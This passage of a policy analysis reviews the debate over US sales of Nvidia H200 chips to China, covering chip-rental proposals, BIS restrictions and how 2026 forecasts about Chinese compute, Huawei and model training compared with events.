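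Jessica Brandt, a fellow at the Council, suggested renting chips to Chinese companies. The United States could cut off access at any time, and each renewal would be another chance to negotiate. American cloud companies would earn money along with Nvidia. Chinese companies were renting many chips abroad, though often from operators that weren't American, until BIS restricted the practice in November 2026. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the restriction could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year, according to Technopolis News. If that estimate is roughly right, Chinese demand abroad was worth far more to Nvidia than its H200 sales in China.

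McGuire also worried about the precedent. If BIS applied the same 50% formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, it could allow 2.5 million GB300s and increase the compute China installed that year by more than 1,000%. Thompson viewed the precedent more favourably, calling the H200 decision a return to the "sliding scale" that Washington had used for decades, letting China buy older technology as American technology improved. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* identifies a weakness in tying exports to American progress: the chips China can buy keep getting better, even if its own do not.

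### The predictions and the events of 2026

H200 sales fell short of forecasts. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS had told Albergotti that he was confident Nvidia would "sell a lot of chips to China." IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers because China had no equivalent and had not restricted them. The Council had said that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, a much better chip, but Beijing blocked most of the sales.

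On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks was already saying that Beijing was rejecting the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence", according to TTNews. He overstated the rejection, since Beijing later let some H200s in, but later events have fit his explanation better than the Council's. Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwells, as Horowitz had suggested it might.

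White House officials were right that few chips would reach China, but mostly because Beijing kept them out. BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, close to the 890,000 that IAPS thought the cap would allow. If Beijing had admitted them all, China's computing power would have grown substantially.

The claim that sales would weaken Huawei was never properly tested, because Chinese companies received too few H200s to replace many Ascend chips. Huawei still could not keep up with demand.

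The prediction that H200s would speed up Chinese training is also untested. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed in the first half of 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Sizeable H200 deliveries didn't begin until August, so they can't explain the improvement. The improvement also doesn't show that large sales would have been harmless, because the leading developers had better chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwells, possibly in data centres abroad.

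Nvidia's revenue from the sales suggests that between 37,000 and 80,000 H200s went to Chinese customers in the quarter to October. That would be 4–8% of the compute Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025, too little to test the forecasts based on millions of chips. But if Beijing let in all 600,000 of the chips in stock in Hong Kong, they would add about 80% as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production.
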